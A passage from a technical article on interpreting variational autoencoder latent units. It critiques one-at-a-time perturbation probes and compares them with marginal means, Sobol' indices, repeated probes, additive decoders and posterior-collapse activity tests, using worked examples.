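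They also applied the Jacobian to the decoder's two hidden layers, after removing inactive units, whose derivatives are not meaningful. In the first layer, a few directions had most of the effect on the image. For every digit except 1, the strongest direction seemed to create a template of the digit, and the others made small adjustments to its style. In the second layer, the effect was spread over many more directions. The closer a layer was to the output, the more local and less meaningful its units' contributions became. This analysis requires the whole Jacobian because it looks for combinations of units instead of testing each one separately.

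*Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) traverses each unit and reduces the result to a map of slopes, which give the rate of change at each location. It then divides the slopes for each of three variables by their standard deviation, so that variables with different units of measurement can be compared. A slope map fits on a page more easily than a full traversal, but it hides thresholds and reversals.

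### From differences to pictures

The usual display is a difference map, in which one colour marks increases and another marks decreases. It shows small changes that a reader would miss when comparing two full images, but it removes the context, so the reader may not recognise what has changed.

Researchers often hide the smaller differences. Hjelm and colleagues display only the voxels beyond two standard deviations. If this means the standard deviation of the values in the same map, passing the threshold doesn't show that the unit has a strong effect, because multiplying every value by 100 would leave the same voxels visible. With normally distributed values, about 2,750 of the 60,465 voxels would pass in every map. The threshold also doesn't test statistical significance, because the decoder's mean output contains no random noise and repeating the calculation gives the same map.

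The sign of a map is arbitrary too. If we replace hᵢ with −hᵢ and flip the sign of the decoder's weights on it, the outputs don't change, and neither does a prior that is symmetric about 0. The random start of training can therefore determine whether raising a unit adds or removes grey matter. Hjelm and colleagues flipped the sign of a map when its voxels beyond the threshold had a negative average, so that most maps would show increases. Anyone who does this must also flip the sign of the unit's values in any later analysis, such as a comparison between patients and controls.

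Reversing a map shows the effect of lowering the unit only if the decoder responds symmetrically, and it may not. Hjelm and colleagues justify the reversal by the symmetry of the prior, which doesn't make the decoder's response symmetric. Their decoder has a hidden layer of softplus units, each of which turns its input a into log(1 + eᵃ). Raising the input from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.62, so a reversed map would show a decrease of 0.62. Lowering the input from 0 to −1 actually decreases the output by 0.38. Running the decoder again with the unit one scale below its centre would give the correct map.

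### Labelling the changes automatically

Looking at maps becomes tedious with many units and many images. Bairouk and colleagues developed an "automatic latent perturbation assistant" to do part of the work. For one image and one latent unit, it goes through these steps:

1. Encode the image, and decode it with the unit two encoder standard deviations higher and lower.
2. Subtract the second output from the first, and divide the result by its largest value.
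3. Keep the top tenth of the values and group neighbouring pixels into regions.
4. Run a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category of object, and give each region its most common category.
5. Count the regions in each category and report the most frequent ones as the meaning of the unit.

On driving images, the assistant linked different units to features such as road edges and the outlines of vehicles.

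The third step keeps the largest signed differences, which are usually the pixels that become brighter as the unit rises. It therefore discards the pixels that darken strongly, which are at the other end of the ranking. The sign of a unit is also arbitrary, so training the same model again could reverse the unit and give it a different label. Ranking the absolute differences would fix both problems.

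The step also keeps a tenth of the pixels (about 1,560 in an image of 78 by 200) however small the differences are, so a unit that has almost no effect still receives a label. Bairouk and colleagues wanted their tool to help with uninformative units, but the labels alone cannot identify them, because dividing by the largest value removes information about the size of the effect.

The steering score does keep the size. It ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 among the tenth of images with the largest steering errors, and from 0 to 0.5 among the tenth with the smallest. The researchers suggest that the high scores reflect difficult conditions, such as unexpected obstacles, and propose using these scores to choose images for further training. Sharp bends could produce the same pattern, since they may require larger steering commands and lead to larger errors.

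### Perturbing a predicted spectrum

*Pic2Spec* encodes an ordinary microscope image of a single cell into 100 latent units. One decoder reconstructs the image, and another predicts the cell's Raman spectrum, a curve of scattered laser light whose peaks reflect the cell's chemical composition. Premachandran and colleagues raise one unit by its standard deviation over the test cells and run the spectral decoder again to get the perturbed spectrum.

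They summarise the response with two numbers, the average absolute change in the spectrum's overall magnitude and the average absolute change in the share of the total that comes from a band near 1,020 cm⁻¹. Most units had little effect on composition, but a few changed it more. The researchers conclude that the model partly separates intensity from chemistry.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because they scaled every measured spectrum to the same total area before training. They then created extra training spectra by randomly changing the intensity by up to 10%, but these changes were unrelated to the cell, so the model could not learn real differences in total intensity from the images. At a fixed area, the magnitude they measure rises when the light is concentrated in fewer, taller peaks, so their "intensity" units may also be changing the shape of the spectrum.

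To isolate shape, they divide each spectrum by its magnitude before subtracting. The difference curves show changes in narrow bands instead of a uniform rise or fall. For display, they use a larger step of three standard deviations. The same bands change in several cells, yet the perturbed spectra keep a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical shape. The score stays high because cosine similarity is computed over the whole spectrum, so local changes barely affect it, even with the larger step.

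Premachandran and colleagues also wanted to know what such a unit corresponds to in the microscope image. They divided the cells into two groups, with low and high values of one composition-sensitive unit. The typical cell area was 1,200 to 1,300 pixels in the low group and 1,000 to 1,100 in the high group. The groups may also differ in other units. Passing the same shift through the model's image decoder would have shown the effect of that unit alone.

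## When the perturbation agrees with the exact effect and when it does not

The one-unit probe and the difference in marginal means are two summaries of the same function. Set the other units to some values h₋ᵢ, raise unit i from its centre by one scale, and record the change in the decoder's mean output:

D(h₋ᵢ) = f(μᵢ + sᵢ, h₋ᵢ) − f(μᵢ, h₋ᵢ)

The probe is the value of D when the other units are at their centres. The difference in marginal means is the average of D over the other units' prior. The two are equal if D is the same at every setting of the other units, and they can also be equal when D varies.

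### Decoders for which the two agree

A linear decoder adds a fixed image for each unit:

f(h) = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here b is a constant image, and each wᵢ is the image that the decoder adds when unit i rises by 1. Raising unit i by its scale sᵢ changes the output by sᵢwᵢ whatever the values of the other units, so the probe and the difference in marginal means both equal sᵢwᵢ.

The two quantities also agree exactly when the decoder is a sum of one-unit functions, f(h) = b + g₁(h₁) + … + gₙ(hₙ), even if those functions curve, level off or reverse direction. Shifting unit i then changes the output by gᵢ(μᵢ + sᵢ) − gᵢ(μᵢ), whatever the values of the other units.

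Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues call decoders of this form additive in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023). Their definition also lets each function take a block of several units. In one of their examples, a scene with two balls, each ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates form a block. The two coordinates of a ball interact, because the pixels that change when it moves right depend on its height, but the balls don't interact with each other.

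A probe of the horizontal coordinate would show the ball disappearing from the middle of the picture and reappearing further right. The difference in marginal means would show a faint dark vertical band beside a faint bright one, because it averages over every height of the ball. The average covers more cases, but the probe's image is easier to recognise as a moving ball.

Many decoders are not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that the usual decoders for scenes with several objects use masks to decide which object appears at each pixel. The masks depend on one another, so changing one object can alter how much of another is visible.

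A nonlinear function at the end of the decoder also breaks additivity. Decoders for black-and-white images usually finish with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns a number a into a probability. Suppose a is 2h₁ plus Gaussian contributions from the other units, with mean 0 and a total standard deviation of 3. When the other contributions are all 0, raising h₁ from 0 to 1 increases the pixel's probability from 0.5 to 0.88, a change of 0.38. Averaged over the other units, the increase is only about 0.22, because many of their settings already put the probability close to 0 or 1. Lachapelle and colleagues note that a known, invertible final function can be undone. Before the sigmoid, a rises by 2 at every setting of the other units, so a probe computed there agrees with the average. Its result is in log-odds, which are harder to picture than brightness.

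The probe and the average can also agree when the units interact. For example, with the pixel h₁ + h₁h₂ from earlier and standard Gaussian units, raising h₁ from 0 to 1 changes the pixel by 1 + h₂. This change averages 1, and the probe also gives 1. But at h₂ = −2 the change is −1, so the pixel gets darker instead of brighter.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) defines orders of interaction that help to separate these cases. With no interaction, two units never affect the same pixel at the same setting. With first-order interaction, they can affect the same pixel, but their contributions add. With second-order interaction, each unit changes the slope of the other's effect at a constant rate. With third-order interaction, that rate varies.

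The probe equals the difference in marginal means if unit i has at most second-order interactions with the other units. D is then either constant or a straight-line function of the other units, so its average equals its value at their means.

Brady and colleagues propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front and back halves of a car have to move together, but the car can move without changing the buildings around it. If they are right, the probe is most likely to mislead when several units describe the same object.

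### The size of the gap

To estimate the disagreement, expand D around the centre to second order in the other units. The first-order terms are proportional to hⱼ − μⱼ and average to zero. The terms that multiply two different units also average to zero, because the factorised prior makes the units independent. Only the squared terms remain, and the average of (hⱼ − μⱼ)² is the variance vⱼ. This gives:

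E[D] − D(μ₋ᵢ) ≈ ½ Σⱼ vⱼ [Cⱼ(μ + sᵢeᵢ) − Cⱼ(μ)]

The sum runs over all units except i, and Cⱼ is the curvature of the output along unit j, ∂²f/∂hⱼ². Each unit j contributes half its variance times the change in Cⱼ that the shift causes, and the gap is approximately the total of these contributions.

Curvature stops the effects of high and low values of unit j from cancelling. If a pixel brightens whether unit j goes up or down, averaging over unit j makes the pixel brighter than it is at the centre. The subtraction removes this extra brightness if it is the same before and after unit i is shifted, so the perturbation differs from the exact effect only if the shift changes the pixel's curvature along unit j.

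Many small contributions can add up, although those with opposite signs cancel. If the curvature changes by 0.01 in the same direction for each of 63 standard Gaussian units, the total gap is about 0.3. Logistic units of scale s have a variance of about 3.29s², so the same change in curvature produces a gap more than three times as large as for Gaussian units of the same scale.

The softplus units in the brain-scan decoder of Hjelm and colleagues curve gently. Suppose the input to one of them is 0 at the centre, the shift raises it by 1, and the other latent units together give it a variance of 1. In the probe, the unit's output rises by 0.62 and its curvature falls from 0.25 to about 0.197. The second-order expansion then gives a gap of −0.027, or about 4% of the probe. With weights of this size, averaging over the other latent units would hardly change the brain maps. Larger weights would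 produce a larger gap, until the expansion stops being reliable.

The expansion fails for decoders with sharp corners. Suppose a pixel is max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), with two standard Gaussian units. At the centre and after the shift, the pixel and its curvature are both 0, so the probe and the estimated gap are also 0. But the marginal mean rises by 0.17, because some values of h₂ take the pixel past the corner. Decoders built from rectified linear units have many such corners, so averaging over actual draws is safer for them.

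### A pixel that hides one of its units

Suppose a pixel's value is h₁(1 + h₂)², where both units are standard Gaussian. If both units start at 0, raising h₁ to 1 raises the pixel from 0 to 1, so the probe for unit 1 is 1. The factor (1 + h₂)² has a mean of 2 over h₂, so the difference in marginal means between h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 0 is 2.

The expansion accounts for the whole difference between the two answers. The pixel's curvature along h₂ is 2h₁, which rises from 0 to 2 when h₁ rises from 0 to 1. Half of 1 × 2 is 1, which equals the difference. The expansion is exact because the pixel has no terms above the second power of h₂.

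For unit 2, the probe gives 0, because the pixel is 0 at every value of h₂ when h₁ is 0. The marginal mean also gives 0, because positive and negative values of h₁ cancel. A researcher who relied on either method would conclude that unit 2 does nothing. But raising h₂ from 0 to 1 takes the pixel from 1 to 4 when h₁ is 1, and from −1 to −4 when h₁ is −1.

The ANOVA decomposition shows where unit 2 went:

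h₁(1 + h₂)² = 2h₁ + h₁(h₂² + 2h₂ − 1)

The first term is the main effect of unit 1, and the second is the interaction, which averages to zero over either unit. Unit 2 has no main effect. The pixel's variance is 10, with 4 from the main effect and 6 from the interaction. Unit 2 is therefore involved in 60% of the variance, even though the pixel's average over unit 1 is the same for every value of unit 2.

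The first-order and total Sobol' indices, mentioned earlier, express this in general form. With all variances taken over the prior, they are:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f|hᵢ]) / Var(f)

Tᵢ = E[Var(f|h₋ᵢ)] / Var(f)

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, describe Sᵢ as the share of the output's variance one would expect to remove by fixing input i. To compute Tᵢ, one instead fixes all the other units, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result over the other units' settings.

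For unit 2, fixing h₁ leaves a variance of 6h₁², which averages 6, so T₂ is 0.6 while S₂ is 0. For unit 1, S₁ is 0.4 and T₁ is 1. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses the gap between the two indices to find interactions between image regions that a classifier relies on. In its example of a face, hiding only an eye or only the mouth may barely lower the classifier's score, while hiding both lowers it a lot. A test that hides one region at a time would rate both as unimportant.

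When the output is an image, each voxel has its own pair of Sobol' indices for each latent unit, so 64 units and 60,465 voxels give 64 maps of each index. These maps show where a unit matters but not the direction or shape of the change, so they supplement difference maps but don't replace them.

### How little of the latent space the probe visits

Engineers and environmental scientists have long argued over the same shortcut, which they call one-at-a-time analysis: changing one input of a model while keeping the others at standard values. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gave a geometric argument against it.

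Saltelli and colleagues restate the argument in their later review. They represent all the combinations of three inputs as a cube with sides of length 1 and start at its centre. Moving one input at a time by ½ in either direction reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. The sphere that just fits inside the cube contains all these points and fills about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube, so one-at-a-time analysis leaves at least 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. The explored share is even smaller than 0.25%, because the points lie only on ten lines through the centre.

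For 64 inputs, the sphere fills about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ of the cube.

UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time from a safe starting point would never reveal this. Yet the practice is common. Saltelli and colleagues examined 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not explore the inputs properly.

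The percentage doesn't measure how wrong the results are. A thousand random points also fill none of the cube's volume, yet they can estimate an average well in any number of dimensions. Random points are better because they change all the inputs together, which lets interactions affect the result. Saltelli and colleagues also say that one-at-a-time analysis is perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear. For a difference in marginal means, that condition is stricter than necessary, because an additive model is enough.

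The probe misses most of a Gaussian latent space for a similar reason, although that space has no corners. If h has 64 independent standard Gaussian units, its squared distance from the centre averages 64, so almost all draws lie at a distance of about 8, give or take 0.7. The probe tests points at distances of 0 and 1, and the chance that a draw lands within a distance of 1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. For 64 logistic units, the typical distance is about 14.5 times the scale parameter.

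The prior density is highest at the centre, but few draws land near it because the region around it has very little volume. A typical draw has many units moderately far from zero at once, whereas the probe moves only one unit at a time.

The problem is smaller if the decoder ignores all but ten units, because the distance that matters is then only about 3.2 rather than 8. Starting from the latent vector of a real example also helps by putting the base point at a more typical distance, though it is still a single point.

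Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, show how much a unit's effect can depend on the base point. They trained a generative adversarial network with 12 latent units on 50,000 photographs and 50,000 outline drawings of shoes. They then moved unit 6 from −2 to 2, starting from each of three random base points. From one base point, the picture never switched between a photograph and a drawing. From the other two it did, but at different values of the unit. A traversal from any one of these base points would have been misleading about what the unit does at the other two.

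They then trained the network further with a penalty on its mixed second derivatives, ∂²f/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. If this derivative is zero, a small change in unit j does not alter the effect of unit i. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that a decoder is additive if these derivatives are zero everywhere. After the extra training, negative values of unit 6 gave drawings and positive values gave shoes from all three base points.

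Reducing interactions makes the probe more trustworthy, but a unit may still control more than one factor. In another of their experiments, on images of two objects, one unit controlled the colours of both objects after the extra training, even though the two colours varied independently in the data. An accurate probe would show that this unit controls both colours.

### Repeating the probe from many base points

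The most direct remedy is to draw several base points from the prior and run the probe from each. Max Morris introduced this approach for slow computer models in 1991. An elementary effect is the change in output when one input moves by a fixed step, divided by the step. Morris computed elementary effects from a random sample of base points and reported their mean and standard deviation. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the method in detail.

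*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) recommends drawing a base point, moving each input in turn from that point, and then repeating the procedure from a new point. Ordinary one-at-a-time analysis uses only one base point, so a researcher who already has the code for a probe only has to put it in a loop. For a 64-unit decoder, 20 base points take 20 × 65 = 1,300 decoder passes.

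The mean absolute effect is also worth reporting, because opposite effects can cancel in the ordinary mean. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a large mean absolute effect with a mean near zero indicates cancellation, and a large standard deviation indicates curvature or interactions. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses the same statistics to sort inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with nonlinear or interacting effects.

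Morris's standard deviation cannot separate curvature from interaction, because the perturbed input's own starting value also varies between base points. The paired draws used earlier to estimate marginal means avoid this, because unit i always starts at its centre and only the other units vary. Any spread in D across pairs must therefore come from interactions. With 20 draws, this method takes 2,560 passes instead of 1,300.

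For the pixel with value h₁(1 + h₂)², unit 1 has an effect of (1 + h₂)² and unit 2 has an effect of 3h₁. The table shows each method's result.

| Measure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the centre | 1 | 0 |
| Mean effect (difference in marginal means) | 2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 2 | 2.39 |
| Standard deviation of the effect | 2.45 | 3 |
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.4 | 0 |
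| Total Sobol' index | 1 | 0.6 |

The mean absolute effect and the standard deviation both reveal unit 2, but they rank it above unit 1, while the total index ranks it below. Kucherenko and Iooss mention that the mean absolute effect often gives a similar ranking to the total index, but that nobody had proved a link between them. The rankings differ for this pixel, so the repeated probe is better for finding units that matter than for ranking them.

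Twenty draws are enough to notice a large spread but not to measure the mean precisely. The standard error for unit 1 would be about 0.55 for a mean of 2.

Derivatives do come with a guarantee. For a Gaussian unit, Kucherenko and Iooss give the bound:

Tᵢ ≤ vᵢ E[(∂f/∂hᵢ)²] / Var(f)

If the average squared derivative is small, the total index must also be small, and a researcher can safely ignore the unit. For the example pixel, the bound on the total index is 1 for unit 1, which is exact, and 0.8 for unit 2, where the true value is 0.6. For a logistic unit of scale s, the general formula replaces the variance with 16s², which makes the bound almost five times as large as it would be with the unit's actual variance.

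Plotting the individual results is often more informative than summarising them. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) developed individual conditional expectation plots for predictive models. These plots show one curve per observation of how the prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. For a decoder, the equivalent is to run a latent traversal from many base points and plot one curve per base point of how a single pixel, or one summary of the image, changes.

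In an additive decoder, these curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. For unit 2 of the example pixel, they are parabolas, some opening upwards and others downwards, that average to a flat line at zero. A reader would see from the curves that the flat average was misleading.

Researchers can also look for interactions near the centre without drawing random base points. Shifting two units together gives a pairwise check:

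f(i and j raised) − f(i raised) − f(j raised) + f(base)

The check gives zero for an additive decoder. For the example pixel, it gives 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3, so it detects the interaction even though the probe for unit 2 is zero. A 64-unit model has 2,016 pairs, so checking them all takes 2,081 passes, including the 65 for the original outputs. The check still misses interactions that appear only away from the centre and those that need three units to move together.

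Peebles and colleagues found a cheaper test that covers all the pairs at once. It moves every unit by a small amount ε in a random direction, up or down, then reverses all the moves and compares the two outputs with the base output:

[f(h + εv) − 2f(h) + f(h − εv)] / ε²

Here v is a vector of random +1s and −1s. For a small enough ε, every v gives the same value unless there are interactions, in which case the variance of the values is twice the sum of the squared mixed derivatives. At the centre, the example pixel gives 4 or −4, depending on whether the two units move in the same direction. Peebles and colleagues typically use just two vectors during training, which is fine because the errors average out over many steps. Two would be too few for a one-off test of a trained decoder. In this example, they would give the same value half the time and miss the interaction.

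### Building the decoder from main effects and interactions

All these methods examine a decoder after training. Märtens and Yau (2020), in *Neural Decomposition*, instead train a decoder whose main effects and interactions are separate networks. Their models combine latent units with known information about each example, such as the treatment that a cell received. With one latent unit z and one known input c, the decoder is:

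f(z, c) = f₀ + f_z(z) + f_c(c) + f_zc(z, c)

The effect of z alone can then be read directly from f_z, without averaging over anything.

However, splitting the decoder into networks does not make their contributions meaningful, because the interaction network receives both inputs and can also learn the main effects. For the example pixel, a model could learn 2h₁ in one network and the rest in the interaction network, or it could learn the whole pixel in the interaction network and leave the others at zero. Both models would fit the data equally well, but the interaction network would account for 60% of the variance in the first and 100% in the second.

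Märtens and Yau therefore require each network to integrate to zero over each of its inputs. An interaction network that meets this condition cannot contain a main effect. The condition also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance.

Training a network to satisfy such constraints is difficult. Märtens and Yau first added a fixed penalty on the squared integral, but the integrals stayed away from zero. When they instead used a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training according to how far the integral is from zero, the integrals oscillated and approached zero slowly. Combining the two methods brought them close to zero much faster. The interaction network needs a separate constraint for every value of each input, so in practice the integrals have to be approximated, for example on a grid. Märtens and Yau recommend checking after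 training that all the integrals are within a chosen tolerance of zero.

These constraints do not match the marginal mean, because the integrals as written weight every value in a range equally, while the latent units have a Gaussian prior. Averaging h₂ evenly from −2 to 2 would give the example pixel a main effect of 2.33h₁ instead of 2h₁. Weighting the integrals by the prior would remove the discrepancy.

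Märtens and Yau tested their constrained model on artificial data with 25 features, where they knew how much of each feature's variance came from z, from c and from the interaction between the two. The model recovered the correct split. A linear decoder missed the nonlinear effects, and the same model without constraints had the right structure but gave an arbitrary split.

They also applied the method to photographs of faces, with one latent unit and four known attributes: gender, smiling, glasses and beard. The latent unit came to encode how dark the background was. Its interactions with the attributes were small and mostly affected pixels where a face met the background, such as those in long hair and at the outer edges of beards. Perturbing the unit under any one combination of attributes would therefore have given a result close to the average across combinations.

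The separate terms also helped with combinations that were missing from the training data. When Märtens and Yau removed every photograph of a smiling man and tested the model on those photographs, its average log-likelihood was −2,497 ± 319, compared with −3,181 ± 630 for an ordinary decoder with the same inputs. The ranges overlap, but the generated faces also looked clearer. The model had no interaction between gender and smiling, so a smile could only change men's and women's faces in the same way. The improvement suggests that this is roughly true of the photographs, and the model would do worse on attributes for which it isn't.

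One example of an interaction comes from data on the expression of 7,500 genes in 820 mouse immune cells, each exposed to one of two bacterial stimulants. The latent unit tracked each cell's progress after exposure, and its effect on the genes *Tnf*, *Rasgefb1* and *Tnfaip3* depended strongly on the stimulant. A traversal for cells given one stimulant would therefore not describe cells given the other, and an average over both would not describe either group. An earlier study had found the same three interactions with a linear model, so they could have come from fitting straight lines to curved data. The more flexible model also found nearly straight lines, which is evidence against this explanation.

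These experiments used only one or two latent units. A 64-unit decoder would need 64 networks for the main effects and 2,016 for the pairs, and including every higher-order interaction would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ networks. Stopping at pairs is the obvious compromise, but the decoder can then only approximate higher-order interactions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found that low-order terms often capture most of the variation in a model's output, but their real examples used tabular data, and an image decoder that moves objects may need higher orders. Their method also works on any trained model, including one with dependent inputs. *Neural-ANOVA* (2024) instead trains networks in a form whose integrals have exact formulas, which makes it quick to split a trained network into main effects and interactions.

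### Where a single probe is enough

A nonzero probe proves that the unit affects the output, at least near the base point. The probe is therefore a good first pass over a large model, because it can find the units with obvious effects and suggest what they do. It cannot show that a unit has no effect, so researchers should retest units with blank maps at other base points before discarding them. For the same reason, findings based on brain maps with strong, clearly located changes are more secure than any conclusion that a unit with a faint map is unimportant.

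When the question is about one patient's scan, perturbing a unit starting from that patient's latent vector is also the right calculation, because averaging over other patients would not measure the effect on that scan.

Even at one second per output, probing a 64-unit model from 20 base points takes about 22 minutes. Unless the decoder is much slower than that, there is little reason to publish a single map without reporting how much it varies across base points.

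## Units with no effect and units without a fixed meaning

A unit with a blank map may still have an effect elsewhere, and the encoder's outputs usually show whether it does with almost no extra computation. Even a clear map does not prove that the unit would mean the same thing in another model trained on the same data, and checking this requires training the model again.

### Why training leaves some units inactive

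Training uses a unit only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than its penalty in the lower bound. Suppose the decoder is linear, the data vary along some direction with variance λ, and p(x|h) has a noise variance of τ² in every pixel. A unit that follows this direction lowers the expected squared error along it from λ to τ². This raises the reconstruction term by ½(λ/τ² − 1), while the average penalty is ½ log(λ/τ²). With λ = 5τ², the gain is 2.0 and the penalty is 0.8, so training uses the unit. If λ is below τ², the noise already accounts for more variation than the data contain along that direction, and the best weight for the unit is zero.

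The encoder then does best by returning the prior for that unit for every data point. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the matching condition for a whole model: every unit collapses once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, the variance along the direction where the data vary most. In a β-VAE, the break-even variance is βτ² instead of τ². *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of linear analysis also predicts the behaviour of large nonlinear VAEs.

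The threshold depends on variance rather than importance, so the model may have no unit for a small change in the brain that matters a great deal for a disease.

In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) tested whether inactive units could also be a failure of optimisation, in which units get stuck early in training and never recover. Trained on handwritten digits, their VAE used only 19 of its 50 latent units. A second model with the same networks but a tighter lower bound, which averages importance weights over 50 draws, used 25. They then swapped the objectives and continued training. The VAE gained three active units, and the other model lost two. Since training with the ordinary bound switched off units that were already working, the objective must be responsible for much of the collapse.

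### Why the map is blank

During training, the decoder receives a random draw from q(h|x). For a collapsed unit, that draw is noise unrelated to the image the decoder has to reconstruct. Any response by the decoder to this noise adds to the squared error, so training removes the response.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the posterior equals the prior exactly when p(x|h) does not depend on h. The argument extends to a single unit hᵢ whose posterior equals its prior, if the encoder matches the true posterior and has no correlations between units. The posterior over all units is then p(hᵢ) times a distribution over the other units. Multiplying by p(x) and dividing by the prior p(h) cancels p(hᵢ), so p(x|h) does not depend on hᵢ, and the unit's probe is zero at every base point.

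Real encoders only approximate the posterior, so small weights can remain in the decoder. If a map's threshold depends on the map's own standard deviation, these weights can look like a real effect.

### Testing whether a unit is active

Burda and colleagues call a unit active if the variance of its encoded mean across the dataset exceeds 0.01. They chose the cut-off by hand, but the variances for each trained model fell into two widely separated groups, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. Removing all the inactive units changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06.

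A unit's average divergence from the prior is an alternative to the variance of its mean, and it is already part of the training objective. If the unit's codes match a standard Gaussian prior over the whole dataset, a variance of 0.01 in the mean corresponds to an average encoder variance of 0.99 and a divergence of about 0.005. However, the divergence also counts a constant offset in the mean, which carries no information. A unit with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 for every data point has a divergence of 0.125, even though its mean does not vary.

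Some researchers use the encoder's variance directly. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2023) counts a unit as active if this variance is below 0.05. In a test on artificial data with six underlying dimensions, six of the model's 20 units passed, and the rest had variances close to 1. This test is much stricter than Burda and colleagues' cut-off of 0.01 for the variance of the mean, which a unit with an encoder variance of 0.5 would pass.

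Such intermediate units seem to be rare. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared the 0.01 rule with a test based on the entropy of the encoded mean, calibrated separately for each model. Across 180 models of four kinds, the two tests classified fewer than 1% of units differently.

The 0.01 rule assumes that each unit has a prior variance of 1. When training also fits the prior, as in the brain-scan model of Hjelm and colleagues, the variance of the encoded mean should first be divided by the unit's prior variance. The divergence needs no correction because it doesn't change when a unit and its prior are rescaled together.

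Averaging over the dataset can also hide a unit that matters for only a few examples. Suppose a unit's encoded mean is 1 for the 1% of scans that show a rare lesion and 0 for all the others. Its variance is 0.0099, so it just fails the test. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) avoids this problem by defining collapse separately for each data point. A simple version of this is to look at each unit's largest divergences as well as its average.

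An inactive unit's encoded mean can still carry information about the data, even though the decoder ignores it. Clapham and colleagues magnified the tiny variations in the encoded means of collapsed units and found that these variations could predict properties of the data, including class labels. This could mislead anyone who standardises the encoded means before giving them to a classifier. A unit might be a good predictor of a diagnosis even though its map is blank. The map would correctly show that the unit has no effect on the decoder's output, but it would not explain the prediction.

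### Blank at one base point or everywhere

Together, the activity test and the probe separate units with no effect from units whose effect is zero only at the base point. A unit with a blank map probably has no effect anywhere near the data if its encoded mean is nearly the same for every example. If the encoded mean varies a lot, the unit almost certainly has an effect somewhere else, because the penalty would otherwise have removed the variation. Unit 2 of the example pixel h₁(1 + h₂)² can have this kind of blank map, because it has no effect when h₁ is 0. Examples that the encoder gives extreme values of the unit are good base points to try next, because the unit probably matters for them.

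Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, compare traversals of active and collapsed units. They trained models with 32 latent units on handwritten characters from many alphabets, then moved one unit from −10 to 10 while holding the others at 0. Their ordinary VAE had two active units, and moving either one changed the characters in a visible, orderly way. Moving a collapsed unit produced a series of different characters unrelated to the unit's value.

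Those characters differ because the decoder draws each pixel at random, given the pixels already drawn. Even two outputs from the same latent vector would differ. A difference map of an inactive unit therefore shows many changes that the unit did not cause. Using the same random numbers for both outputs removes these changes.

Tu and colleagues also moved from the centre to a random point at a distance of 10, which changes all 32 units at once, and the characters changed in an orderly way. When they repeated this with the two active units held at 0, the orderly change disappeared, even though the other 30 units still varied.

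An ordinary VAE had five active units out of 8, seven out of 16 and only four out of 64. To make more units active, Tu and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between a latent vector and the one obtained by decoding it and encoding the result. With this penalty, 26 of 32 units were active. But the total divergence was only 2.55, or about 0.1 per active unit, and some traversals showed only subtle changes, so a unit can pass the activity test without having a strong effect.

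*Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (Kato, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) ordered traversals by the variance of each unit's code over a set of face photographs. In a β-VAE with 256 units, this variance was close to 1 for every unit, and several of the nine top-ranked units had no visible effect, because the code includes the encoder's noise. A precise unit might get 0.99 of its variance from its mean and 0.01 from the noise, while a collapsed unit might get 0 from its mean and 1 from the noise. The test of Burda and colleagues works because it uses only the variance of the mean.

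Kato and colleagues' own model adds the same amount of noise to every unit and learns the prior instead of fixing it. Equal steps along any two units then change the output by the same amount, so units whose values vary more have a larger effect on the images. The variance was concentrated in a few units, and traversing each of the nine units with the largest variance visibly changed the face.

### Rotating the latent space

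Even when an active unit has a clear map, chance may determine what it controls. Suppose a linear decoder has two units with standard Gaussian priors. Raising unit 1 adds grey matter to the hippocampus, and raising unit 2 adds it to the cerebellum. If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and build the opposite rotation into the decoder, raising one new unit adds grey matter to both regions, and raising the other adds it to the cerebellum and removes it from the hippocampus. Each effect is 0.71 times its former size.

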